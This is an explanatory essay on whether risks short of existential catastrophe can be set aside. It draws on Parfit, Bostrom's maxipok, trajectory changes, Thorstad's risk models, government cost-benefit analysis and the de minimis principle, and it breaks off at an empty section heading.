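# Can lesser risks be ignored because they do not directly cause existential catastrophe?

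## The argument for setting lesser risks aside

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. An existential risk is a threat that could cause such an event, or the probability of one. Some philosophers, researchers and donors think reducing existential risk is the most important work there is, because the whole future depends on it. A conventional war, a pandemic like Covid-19, two or three degrees of warming, or the slow decay of a country's courts and parliament would probably not end humanity. This raises the question of whether people who care most about humanity's long-term survival can set such dangers aside.

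Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom (2002), who in *Existential Risks* sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. In his terms, a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable, while a genocide is terminal for the people it destroys but local. Only a danger that is both global and terminal is existential. Extinction is the clearest case, but in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) also counts some futures in which people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

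A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster, often defined as one that kills at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. It is existential only if humanity never recovers. A lesser risk is one that would not directly cause an existential catastrophe, though it could still kill a billion people.

### From Parfit's comparison to maxipok

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the thought experiment behind much of this literature in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes, which Bostrom quotes at length:

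1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which step down is bigger. He expected most people to choose the step from peace to the 99% war, but he thought the second step was much bigger. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Civilisation could resume after the 99% war, but the last 1% of deaths would prevent nearly everything that humanity might ever have done.

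The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war, or their descendants, would rebuild. With today's population of 8 billion, there would be 80 million survivors. If neither they nor their descendants ever rebuilt, the war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and much of the difference Parfit saw between it and a war that kills everyone would disappear.

Bostrom estimated the loss by assuming that a life usually has positive value, that this value adds up across people, and that it does not matter when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. If the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or roughly 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point then saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is the change in probability (10⁻⁸) multiplied by the number of lives.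 This is a hundred times the value of saving a million people for certain. His estimate is cautious because it excludes space settlement and minds running on computers.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), as the Forethought research organisation's paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recounts, Bostrom argued that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who adds up all wellbeing and is neutral about risk. His more general rule, maxipok, is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible, where an OK outcome is any future without an existential catastrophe. He stated it in 2002 and again in 2013, and both times he called it at best a rule of thumb, since there are plainly other moral ends. He meant it to stop altruists from scattering scarce effort over projects that feel good and achieve little. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects even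 the rule of thumb, arguing that people can also change how good the future is if humanity survives.

### The four steps

Maxipok does not mention wars or pandemics. To get from it to the conclusion that someone may ignore a particular lesser risk takes an argument, which people more often assume than write out:

1. The probability of existential catastrophe matters overwhelmingly.
2. This risk does not directly cause an existential catastrophe.
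3. So it adds nothing to that probability, or too little to count.
4. So we can ignore it.

The weak point is the move from step 2to step 3, because step 2 is about the immediate outcome of a disaster and step 3 is about everything that might follow from it. A disaster that humanity survives can still make the next one more likely or harder to survive.

A little probability theory makes the gap exact. Let L be the lesser disaster and X an existential catastrophe. The amount that L adds to the probability of X is

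P(L) × [P(X given L) − P(X given no L)].

The first factor is how likely the disaster is. The bracket is how much more likely an existential catastrophe is in a world where L has happened than in one where it has not. L must cause this difference. If something else, such as a hostile rivalry between great powers, causes both L and X, then L may accompany X without making it more likely. Step 3 requires the product to be close to zero, but Step 2 is only the claim that L is not itself an X, which doesn't limit the size of the bracket.

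Bostrom's view of a limited nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, is an example of a step 2 judgement. He denies that such a war counts as existential, because humanity's long-run potential would survive it. This may well be right about the direct outcome, but it does not address how the war would change the odds of a larger one in the following decades.

Bostrom does not accept step 3 as a general rule either. He argues in a 2013 paper that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on the total amount of existential risk would almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit to those people. By the same reasoning, the most important effect of a disaster that killed a billion people would be on humanity's later chances. He adds that the effect could be positive or negative, and elsewhere in the paper he allows that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might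 shock people into taking the larger dangers seriously. The bracketed term can therefore be negative, and a lesser disaster could in principle leave humanity safer. That possibility does not support step 3, because a large negative effect is not negligible.

Step 4 has a separate problem. Even if a disaster adds nothing to existential risk, we can't ignore it unless existential risk is all that matters. Step 1 must therefore mean this for the argument to work. If existential risk merely matters most, the disaster is a lower priority but still matters.

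### A worked example

In a world of 8 billion people, hypothetical event A has a 10% chance of killing 10% of the population, and hypothetical event B has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 800 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 80 million | 8 million |
| Chance of extinction it adds, direct effects only | 0 | 0.1% |
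| Chance of extinction it adds, if A's occurrence raises that chance by one percentage point | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Anyone who counts only people now alive should worry about A ten times as much as B. Counting future generations reverses the order if extinction would prevent more than 72 billion future lives. At 72 billion, B's toll including people now alive would be 80 billion, and 0.1% of that is 80 million, the same as A's expected toll. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, B's expected toll is about ten trillion, more than a hundred thousand times A's. This adds probabilities to Parfit's comparison, and on these figures someone following maxipok would work on B and leave A alone.

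Suppose, as in the last row of the table, that A would leave governments weaker and rivals more hostile, raising the chance of later extinction by one percentage point. Since A has a 10% chance of happening, it now adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of extinction, the same as B. It also still has its 80 million expected direct deaths, so someone who cares about both present and future people should regard A as the worse of the two.

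The comparison between A and B depends on the figure of one percentage point, which is invented. If the figure were a tenth of a point, A would contribute a tenth as much to extinction risk as B, and if it were five points, five times as much. If the true figure is zero, setting A aside on grounds of extinction risk is sound. But the figure has to come from evidence about what disasters do to the societies that survive them, and nobody can infer it from A's death toll.

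### Three reasons that sound alike

When someone says that a danger "isn't existential" and moves on, the remark may stand for any of three claims.

One reason to set a risk aside is that its outcome is not severe enough. Ord (2020) uses severity to limit the scope of *The Precipice*, a book-length survey of existential risk. He has to "set aside many important risks that fall short of this bar", including new dark ages, "terrible though they would be". A book can restrict its topic in this way without implying anything about how a government should spend its budget. A severity threshold is a much stronger commitment, since it gives little or no weight to any outcome less bad than a set level. Maxipok works as such a threshold if someone applies it literally and treats every outcome short of existential catastrophe as equally "OK". Bostrom did not want his categories read that way. He says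 explicitly that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable, and his examples of endurable events include a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade.

A different claim is that the outcome would be severe enough but is too improbable to consider. In the same paper, Bostrom leaves supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, loss of biodiversity and the build-up of air pollution off his list of possible causes of sudden extinction because he thinks they are too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. Any list has to leave some things out, so these omissions don't commit him to a probability threshold (or de minimis principle), the disputed rule that a decision-maker may ignore any risk below some small probability.

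Two of Bostrom's examples, biodiversity loss and air pollution, show how easily the claims about severity and probability can be confused. Both are already happening, but he judged it unlikely that either would wipe out humanity. A reader who remembers only that he excluded them as "too unlikely" could think the low probability was a reason to dismiss these problems entirely, rather than only their most extreme version.

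The remaining claim is that the danger is real but other work should come first. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an essay defending the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, relies mostly on this claim. It explains that many longtermists choose problems by how important, neglected, and tractable they are, where tractable means that extra effort would bring more progress. Longtermists put fewer resources into climate change than into engineered pandemics or the safety of artificial intelligence, partly because so many other people already work on the climate.

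Which risk should come first depends on how much money or effort can reduce each one, as well as on its size. In the version of the example where A and B each add 0.1% to the chance of extinction, suppose a given sum could halve the probability of A but reduce the probability of B by only a tenth. Spending it on A would then remove five times as much extinction risk. If the same sum could instead halve B and reduce A by only a tenth, B should come first, though both risks would be as large as before. Giving a risk priority therefore means that the next unit of money or effort should go to it, and that may change if other funders stop working on other risks. This kind of priority cannot justify everyone ignoring a problem, because it often depends on someone else working on that problem.

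### The charge of dismissal

Critics say that, whatever their stated position, longtermists in practice dismiss disasters that matter. The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, made the best-known version of this charge in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). The essay opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change is not going to be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself uncontrollably. Torres sees this attitude as part of a secular religion that claims to address humanity's deepest problems but really serves the preferences of elites. Rupert Read makes a similar complaint in *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism* (The Conversation), saying that some longtermists treat climate breakdown as a fairly minor issue because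 they believe it is not fully existential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, extends the complaint to world wars, mass enslavement and epidemics, none of which counts as existential under Bostrom's definition.

In the sentence that critics quote most, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst catastrophes so far, including the world wars and the Black Death, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

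Defenders answer that ranking a problem lower does not mean dismissing it. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* separates three questions that it accuses Torres of merging: whether longtermists care about climate change, whether climate change makes extinction or unrecoverable collapse more likely, and whether "existential risk" is the right name for it. Calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not excuse the murder. The essay also points out that Torres quotes Bostrom describing a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next line, in which Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps view both such a disaster and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

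On the question of attitude the defenders seem to me right to insist on the distinction, but it does not rescue the "ripples" sentence.

That sentence also makes the factual claim that these events did not determine the long-term fate of the species. Bostrom later supported a related point with a graph of world population, on which the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show. A population curve can show how quickly births made up for deaths, but not whether a war changed the odds of a later extinction. The Second World War produced the atomic bomb, and Bostrom names the bomb's first detonation as the first man-made existential risk. Physicists might have built the bomb later in peacetime, so it is debatable how much of the danger is due to the war, but calling the war a "ripple" assumes that little of it is.

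*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* acknowledges that longtermists disagree about how far climate change could provoke war between great powers, slow technological progress or hinder recovery after a collapse. Each of these effects could make the bracket in the formula larger than zero.

*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that many of the criticisms apply to Bostrom but not to newer statements of the view, especially Ord's. Climate change is a fair test of this claim. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of *The Precipice*, Kritika Maheshwari reports that Ord does not consider climate change a direct existential risk but does consider it a significant risk factor, which is something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe whether or not it could cause one directly. Ord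 therefore accepts step 2 for climate change but rejects step 3.

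## Moral arguments about where to draw the line of severity

Step 1 of the argument for ignoring lesser risks is that the probability of existential catastrophe matters overwhelmingly. Someone who accepts it draws a line at existential catastrophe and treats all futures without one as about equally good. That simplification does little harm if those futures really are about equally good, or if nobody alive today can affect which of them happens. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that neither condition holds.

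The moral arguments start from the word "drastic" in Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Since the definition already covers some outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, it is odd to include only the drastic ones. By this definition, a future that is permanently 5% worse than it could have been is not an existential catastrophe. Yet on Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a 5% loss is equivalent to losing 500 trillion lives. Such a loss is an example of a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

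### Splitting the value of an action

MacAskill and Assadi compare any action x with a baseline action b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they have. The expected gain from doing x is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person does x, and Pb is that probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if the person does x and no existential catastrophe occurs, and Kb is the same under the baseline.

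The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. Their sum is PxKx − PbKb, the difference in expected value if a future with an existential catastrophe counts as zero. Someone who applies maxipok literally considers only Px − Pb.

*Beyond Existential Risk* shows how this can go wrong by describing a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons capable of killing everyone. Governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If the baseline future has a value of 1, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential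 impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The world government therefore makes things worse by 0.04, but someone following maxipok would still create it.

MacAskill and Assadi chose these numbers to make the point, and other numbers would reverse the conclusion. Creating the world government would be right if it made the future only half a percent worse, or if it made the future 5% worse but the terrorists posed a 10% risk. The case still establishes that the two kinds of impact trade off against each other, at a rate anyone can calculate from the figures.

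The same trade-off applies to lesser disasters. Suppose a world war has a 10% chance of happening and would leave behind institutions that permanently make the future 2% worse. Preventing it is worth about 0.002 on this scale, as much as removing 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk, even if the war would not make later extinction more likely. So a lesser disaster can matter in the long run by lowering either the chance of avoiding catastrophe or the value of the future that follows.

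### Whether futures are all or nothing

Bostrom's reason for leaving out trajectory impact was that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into an assumption they call Dichotomy: the possible values of the future form two tight clusters, one near zero and one very high, and no action can move the future outside both. If that is true, and if differences within a cluster are small, the only thing worth changing is the probability that the future falls in the high-value cluster. They consider and reject three defences of this assumption.

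Bostrom hints that any civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the best possible value might go on to reach 90%, much as a planet's gravity pulls in anything that comes close enough. An immortal dictator who controls the whole world is a counterexample. He might find out what is morally best and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments so that they can't change his mind.

A more careful version of the convergence argument is based on how people use wealth. As most people get richer, each extra dollar spent on themselves benefits them less, while each extra dollar spent on doing good keeps achieving about as much as the last. A person's utility is then U = f(x) + g(y), where x is goods for oneself, y is moral goods, f levels off and g is nearly linear. Anyone with even a weak wish to do good would therefore devote almost all of a vast fortune to it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some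 selfish wants, such as wanting to live as long as possible, do not level off, and that people's moral aims may be mistaken, as when someone spends the surplus on temples to a favourite god because they think building them is the highest good.

Dichotomy might also hold if value has a ceiling. On this view, the value of an outcome always rises with total wellbeing but never passes some upper limit, and most flourishing civilisations would get close to that limit. The idea has intuitive support. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth, and say they would not give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

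But the ceiling on value would have to be in a convenient place, low enough for most futures to approach it and high enough that the present world is nowhere near it. Suffering also does not seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst possible futures would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best are good. Even a minuscule chance of such a future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. This view is therefore a poor defence of maxipok, because someone who held it might want to hasten extinction.

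The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is enormously better than almost any other likely use. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. On this view, a civilisation that makes anything else has a future worth almost nothing compared with the superb future of one that makes valorium. More precisely, the claim is that the other worthwhile uses average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

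Human experience offers conflicting evidence on this. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest. But the felt strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic, which seems right because we can learn little about the best use of a galaxy from a survey of people's most intense experiences.

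Their more general objection is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If people who make valorium control 20% of the accessible universe, the future has about 20% of its possible value even if everyone else produces nothing worthwhile. Raising their share from 20% to 21% would be a lasting improvement, but it would not prevent an existential catastrophe. The objection is strongest when there are only a few groups. If resources are divided among millions of groups, their differences may average out and nobody today could do much to shift the average, so survival might be the main thing left to influence.

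MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of futures should average the two, which puts substantial probability on futures of middling value. They acknowledge that this argument is too quick, because if the best futures would be far better in the worlds where Dichotomy holds, those worlds could dominate the calculation even if their probability is modest. They reply that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories, and that the methods which favour a high-stakes theory favour any theory with still higher stakes even more, without limit.

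### Whether lesser changes last

Maxipok can also be defended without Dichotomy. Perhaps the effects of wars, revolutions and dictatorships all eventually fade, so that only an existential catastrophe can make a permanent difference. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this view supports a narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation originating from humanity survives. Few supporters of maxipok would accept that rule, because an artificial intelligence that wiped people out and continued civilisation without them would satisfy it.

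MacAskill and Assadi also think the view is false, because civilisation could enter a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They call this lock-in and judge it at least as likely this century as extinction. One mechanism is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. An AGI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload old versions to check that its goals had not drifted. The other mechanism is space settlement, because the distances between stars may make a settled star system so easy to defend that whoever arrives first keeps it indefinitely.

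Events well before the lock-in could affect how it turns out. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to develop the means to hold on for another twenty, and then use AGI to make the regime permanent. MacAskill and Assadi therefore count whether today's most powerful countries remain democracies among the things that could have an indefinite effect.

Their estimate of the likelihood of lock-in is a judgement, not derived from data. Lock-in also has to be extraordinarily durable to have its full effect. Suppose a regime has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down each year, because its enforcers' values shift or an error lets reformers in. It would last a million years on average, a thousandth of the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. If life under it were half as good, the loss would be about 0.05% of the value of that future. But that is still equivalent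 to five trillion lives on Bostrom's figures, so lesser changes do not have to last forever to matter a great deal.

Whether a disaster matters in the long run therefore depends largely on when it happens and how complete the recovery is. A world war that replaced several democracies with dictatorships shortly before a lock-in could make the future permanently worse, even if population and output returned to normal within a generation. If institutions and values also recovered fully, the war would not change the long-run trajectory, and someone who cared only about the long run could ignore it unless it raised the risk of a later catastrophe.

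MacAskill and Assadi suggest replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This threshold applies to the expected change and sets no minimum severity for the outcome. For example, a choice that shifts the chance of permanently losing 2% of the future's value by five percentage points would just meet it.

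### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Supporters of maxipok can reply that Bostrom offered it only as a heuristic, and that a single awkward case like the world government cannot refute a heuristic. Its merit depends on how often it leads to good decisions, compared with other rules the same people might realistically follow.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the much stricter principle that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to nearly the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. Many people who find maxipok useful would not accept this principle.

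A heuristic can also rely on a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent would eliminate more than 90% of the future's value. They would then be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. There would be exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a good civilisation and a bad one, but the rule would usually lead to the right choice.

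Maxipok also has a practical advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that could end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent, and anyone who tried to bring about such an agreement would be taking sides.

These replies are enough to defend maxipok as a heuristic for choosing a career or dividing up a research budget, but they give less support for dismissing a particular lesser risk. Heuristics have exceptions, and a disaster that could permanently reshape governments is an obvious candidate.

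### If populations do not bounce back

Even without lock-in, an ordinary disaster could have permanent effects if the population never recovered. Parfit's comparison assumed that it would recover. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) test this assumption against economists' models of how many children people have. For the sake of argument, they accept the ethical premise that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, regardless of when people live them.

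One measure of a disaster is its long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost, divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. For extinction, both percentages are 100, so the ratio is 1. A disaster that killed 10% of people now but only 0.1% of all present and future lives would have a ratio of 0.01. If it left the population 10% smaller forever, the ratio would be 1, the same as for extinction.

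A ratio of 1 means that an extra dollar spent on preventing the disaster does as much good as one spent on preventing extinction, not that the disaster is as bad as extinction. Suppose governments care only about people now alive, and divide their spending so that an extra dollar does equal good, by their measure, on every danger. They count a disaster that kills 10% of people as a tenth as bad as extinction, so they stop spending on it when an extra dollar would still reduce its probability ten times as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction. If a donor who cares about the future also counts the disaster as a tenth as bad, the larger reduction in probability offsets the smaller loss, and the donor's dollar does equal good on either danger.

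Let Ci(mi) be the probability of disaster i when governments spend mi on preventing it, and Ci′ the rate at which extra spending changes that probability. Let U be the expected number of present lives and W the expected number of present and future lives, with subscript 0 for a world without disaster and i for a world with disaster i. Governments spend so that Ci′(Ui − U0) equals the same constant λ for every disaster. The donor's gain from an extra dollar is Ci′(Wi − W0), which therefore equals λ times the ratio (Wi − W0)/(Ui − U0).

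Among dangers to population, extinction risk is the best one to spend on only if the ratio for every lesser disaster is below 1. That requires the population to recover at least partially, and Alexandrie and Eden find that recovery depends on why people have children. In a summary of the 2025 version of their work, Alexandrie also distinguishes disasters that kill people but leave everything else intact, as a pandemic might, from those that destroy people and resources in equal proportion.

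| Model | Does the population recover if only people die? | Does it recover if people, capital and natural resources shrink by the same share? |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian: resources limit the population | Yes | No |
| Barro–Becker: parents weigh economic costs and benefits | Not necessarily, and the loss can grow | No |
| Social determinants: norms set family size | Probably not | No |

If half of all people vanished, each survivor would have twice as much land and machinery to work with, and wages would rise, as living standards did after the Black Death. In the Malthusian model, people use the extra resources to raise more children until the population is back at its limit. In the Barro–Becker model, higher wages could raise or lower the number of children, since parents can afford more but lose more pay when they take time off to raise them. If norms set family size, the survivors have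 as many children each as they would have had anyway, and the population always remains smaller than it would otherwise have been.

A disaster that destroys half of everything, including people, leaves each survivor with about as much capital as before. Wages and wealth per person stay the same, so nobody has an economic reason to have more children, and the population stays half the size it would have been. Alexandrie and Eden also note that even the Malthusian model does not imply that saving lives is the best option, because a permanent increase in natural resources would permanently raise the population. By the same logic, a disaster that permanently ruined farmland would permanently lower the population.

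These results hold only if the models keep describing human behaviour accurately for an immense length of time, and Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their estimates. The ratio also assumes that governments have already divided their spending sensibly among all dangers. If they have neglected one, an extra dollar spent on it may do far more good than the ratio implies. Donors can also rarely fund protection against disasters of only one size. Better surveillance for new diseases, for example, makes both mild and terrible pandemics less likely. Still, the argument does show that claims about recovery need separate evidence.

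### If the danger never goes away

Bostrom multiplies a tiny cut in existential risk by a billion years of human life. Thorstad objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* that if existential risk is as high as many longtermists believe, humanity is unlikely to survive that long, whatever anyone does this century.

His simplest model assumes a constant extinction risk r in every century and a value v for each century that humanity survives. An effort that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f adds fr to the chance of surviving the century. Because survivors face the same risk in every later century, surviving this one has an expected value of v/r. The effort is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on the level of risk. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century of human survival.

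Suppose later centuries are better than the present one, with values v, 2v, 3v and so on. If the risk per century is r, an effort that reduces it by a fraction f is worth fv/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is at most five times the value of the present century. In this model, someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times higher should value reducing it by a given fraction a hundred times less. Thorstad observes that people who make alarming predictions to win support for work on existential risk may have been strengthening the case against it.

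His simplest model can reverse the earlier comparison between event A, with a 10% chance of killing 10% of humanity, and event B, with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose there are 10 billion lives in each century and the background risk is 20% per century. The expected number of future lives is then 50 billion, and the expected loss from B is 0.1% of that, or 50 million. A's expected death toll is 80 million, so A is worse even if humanity recovers from it completely. If the background risk is 1% per century, the expected number of future lives is a trillion, the expected loss from B is a billion, and B is worse again.

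Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's published estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. On their most favourable model, this costs $0.125 to $5 per year of life saved. Assuming a total extinction risk of 20% per century raises the cost to $50 to $200. If the spending reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is $250 to $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100, so on these assumptions ordinary life-saving does more good.

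Thorstad also doubts that the future population will be close to 10¹⁶. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. Event B becomes worse than event A only if more than 72 billion people are still to be born, so on this projection A remains worse. But the projection extends present trends over many centuries. Fertility could rise again, and Thorstad advises a healthy degree of uncertainty.

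The main reply to Thorstad's models is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad considers it the only viable way to combine high present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it, and he thinks it is unlikely to be true. But defending that value does not require confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, after this century, the risk drops permanently to one in 10,000 per century. In that case, surviving this century would secure a future worth about 10,000v. Cutting a present risk of 20% by a fraction f is then worth at least 0.1 × 0.2f × 10,000v = 200fv, which is 200 times as much as in the model with constant risk.

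A 10% chance isn't obviously too generous. Some dangers come from a transition, such as the first creation of machines far more capable than people, and may not recur if humanity survives it. Uncertainty about the risk also makes a long future more likely, because humanity would last much longer if the risk turned out to be low.

This reply restores much of the value of preventing existential catastrophe, although most of that value now comes from a minority of hopeful scenarios. But it does not support ignoring lesser risks, because if the next century or two are the most dangerous that humanity will ever face, they are also the worst time for a war or pandemic that leaves governments less able to cope.

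### What present people would pay to avoid

A government has reason to prevent large disasters even if it gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. This threshold is much higher than the usual 10% of humanity, but such an event could still leave billions alive.

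Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at 17% or more over the next century, based mostly on Ord's estimates. That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley propose measures including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

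That cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

The reduction in catastrophe risk of 0.1 percentage points is the most uncertain number here. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar because it means that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. The measures would still break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error, but no trial or historical frequency supports either figure.

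Their argument about smaller pandemics is stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe happen about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures on their list would cost. A government could justify those measures without believing that a pandemic will ever kill billions, and they would also reduce the risk of extinction.

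The choice of threshold matters a lot for nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of one that amounts to an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. With the same total budget, a government that cared overwhelmingly about the long term would probably move some money from nuclear dangers to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley accept this but add that nuclear war is also a risk factor for other catastrophes, so the danger is greater than the 0.1% suggests. They say the same about climate change.

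They also argue that governments should not go much further than cost-benefit analysis supports. A policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations could mean cutting social security and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would reject it. The extra safety would be modest anyway, because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

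Some projects, such as refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year.

This advice is for governments. A private donor who cares mainly about the far future could agree that the state should prevent Covid-sized pandemics and nuclear war, and still spend their own money on something else, as long as the state does its part. But according to Shulman and Thornley, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and funding to prevent future pandemics rose very little even after Covid-19.

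## Arguments about ignoring very small probabilities

Someone may accept that a regional war or a severe pandemic could lead indirectly to human extinction, and still think the chance is too small to bother with. The de minimis principle makes this a general rule, under which a decision-maker may ignore any risk whose probability is below a set threshold. Ignoring a risk means leaving it out of the decision, whereas a patient who accepts a drug's common side effects has weighed them against its benefits.

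The everyday reason for wanting such a rule is that attention is limited. A regulator cannot investigate every way that every product might hurt someone. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, the philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) mention the electromagnetic fields of mobile phones as a possible example of a risk small enough to ignore. They oppose the principle but acknowledge that a cut-off could sometimes lead to the same decision as a full cost-benefit analysis, because tiny probabilities may cost much more to eliminate than larger ones.

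The other reason comes from decision theory. On the standard view, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A tiny probability can then determine the decision if enough is at stake. Kosonen's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, retells a story in which a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The brewery developing the vaccine needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint of its ale. Pascal is almost certain that this is a lie, but on Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity is worth 10,000 lives.

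Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk has the same form, so a rule that let Pascal keep his £2 might also remove much of the reason to work on existential risk.

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in the eighteenth century, in response to a gambling problem. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. The chance that the first head comes on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so each length of game adds $1 to the expected winnings. Since the game can be any length, the expected winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone would give their life savings to play. The naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, which was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. This removes every game longer than 13 flips and reduces the expected winnings to about $13.

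### Choosing the cut-off

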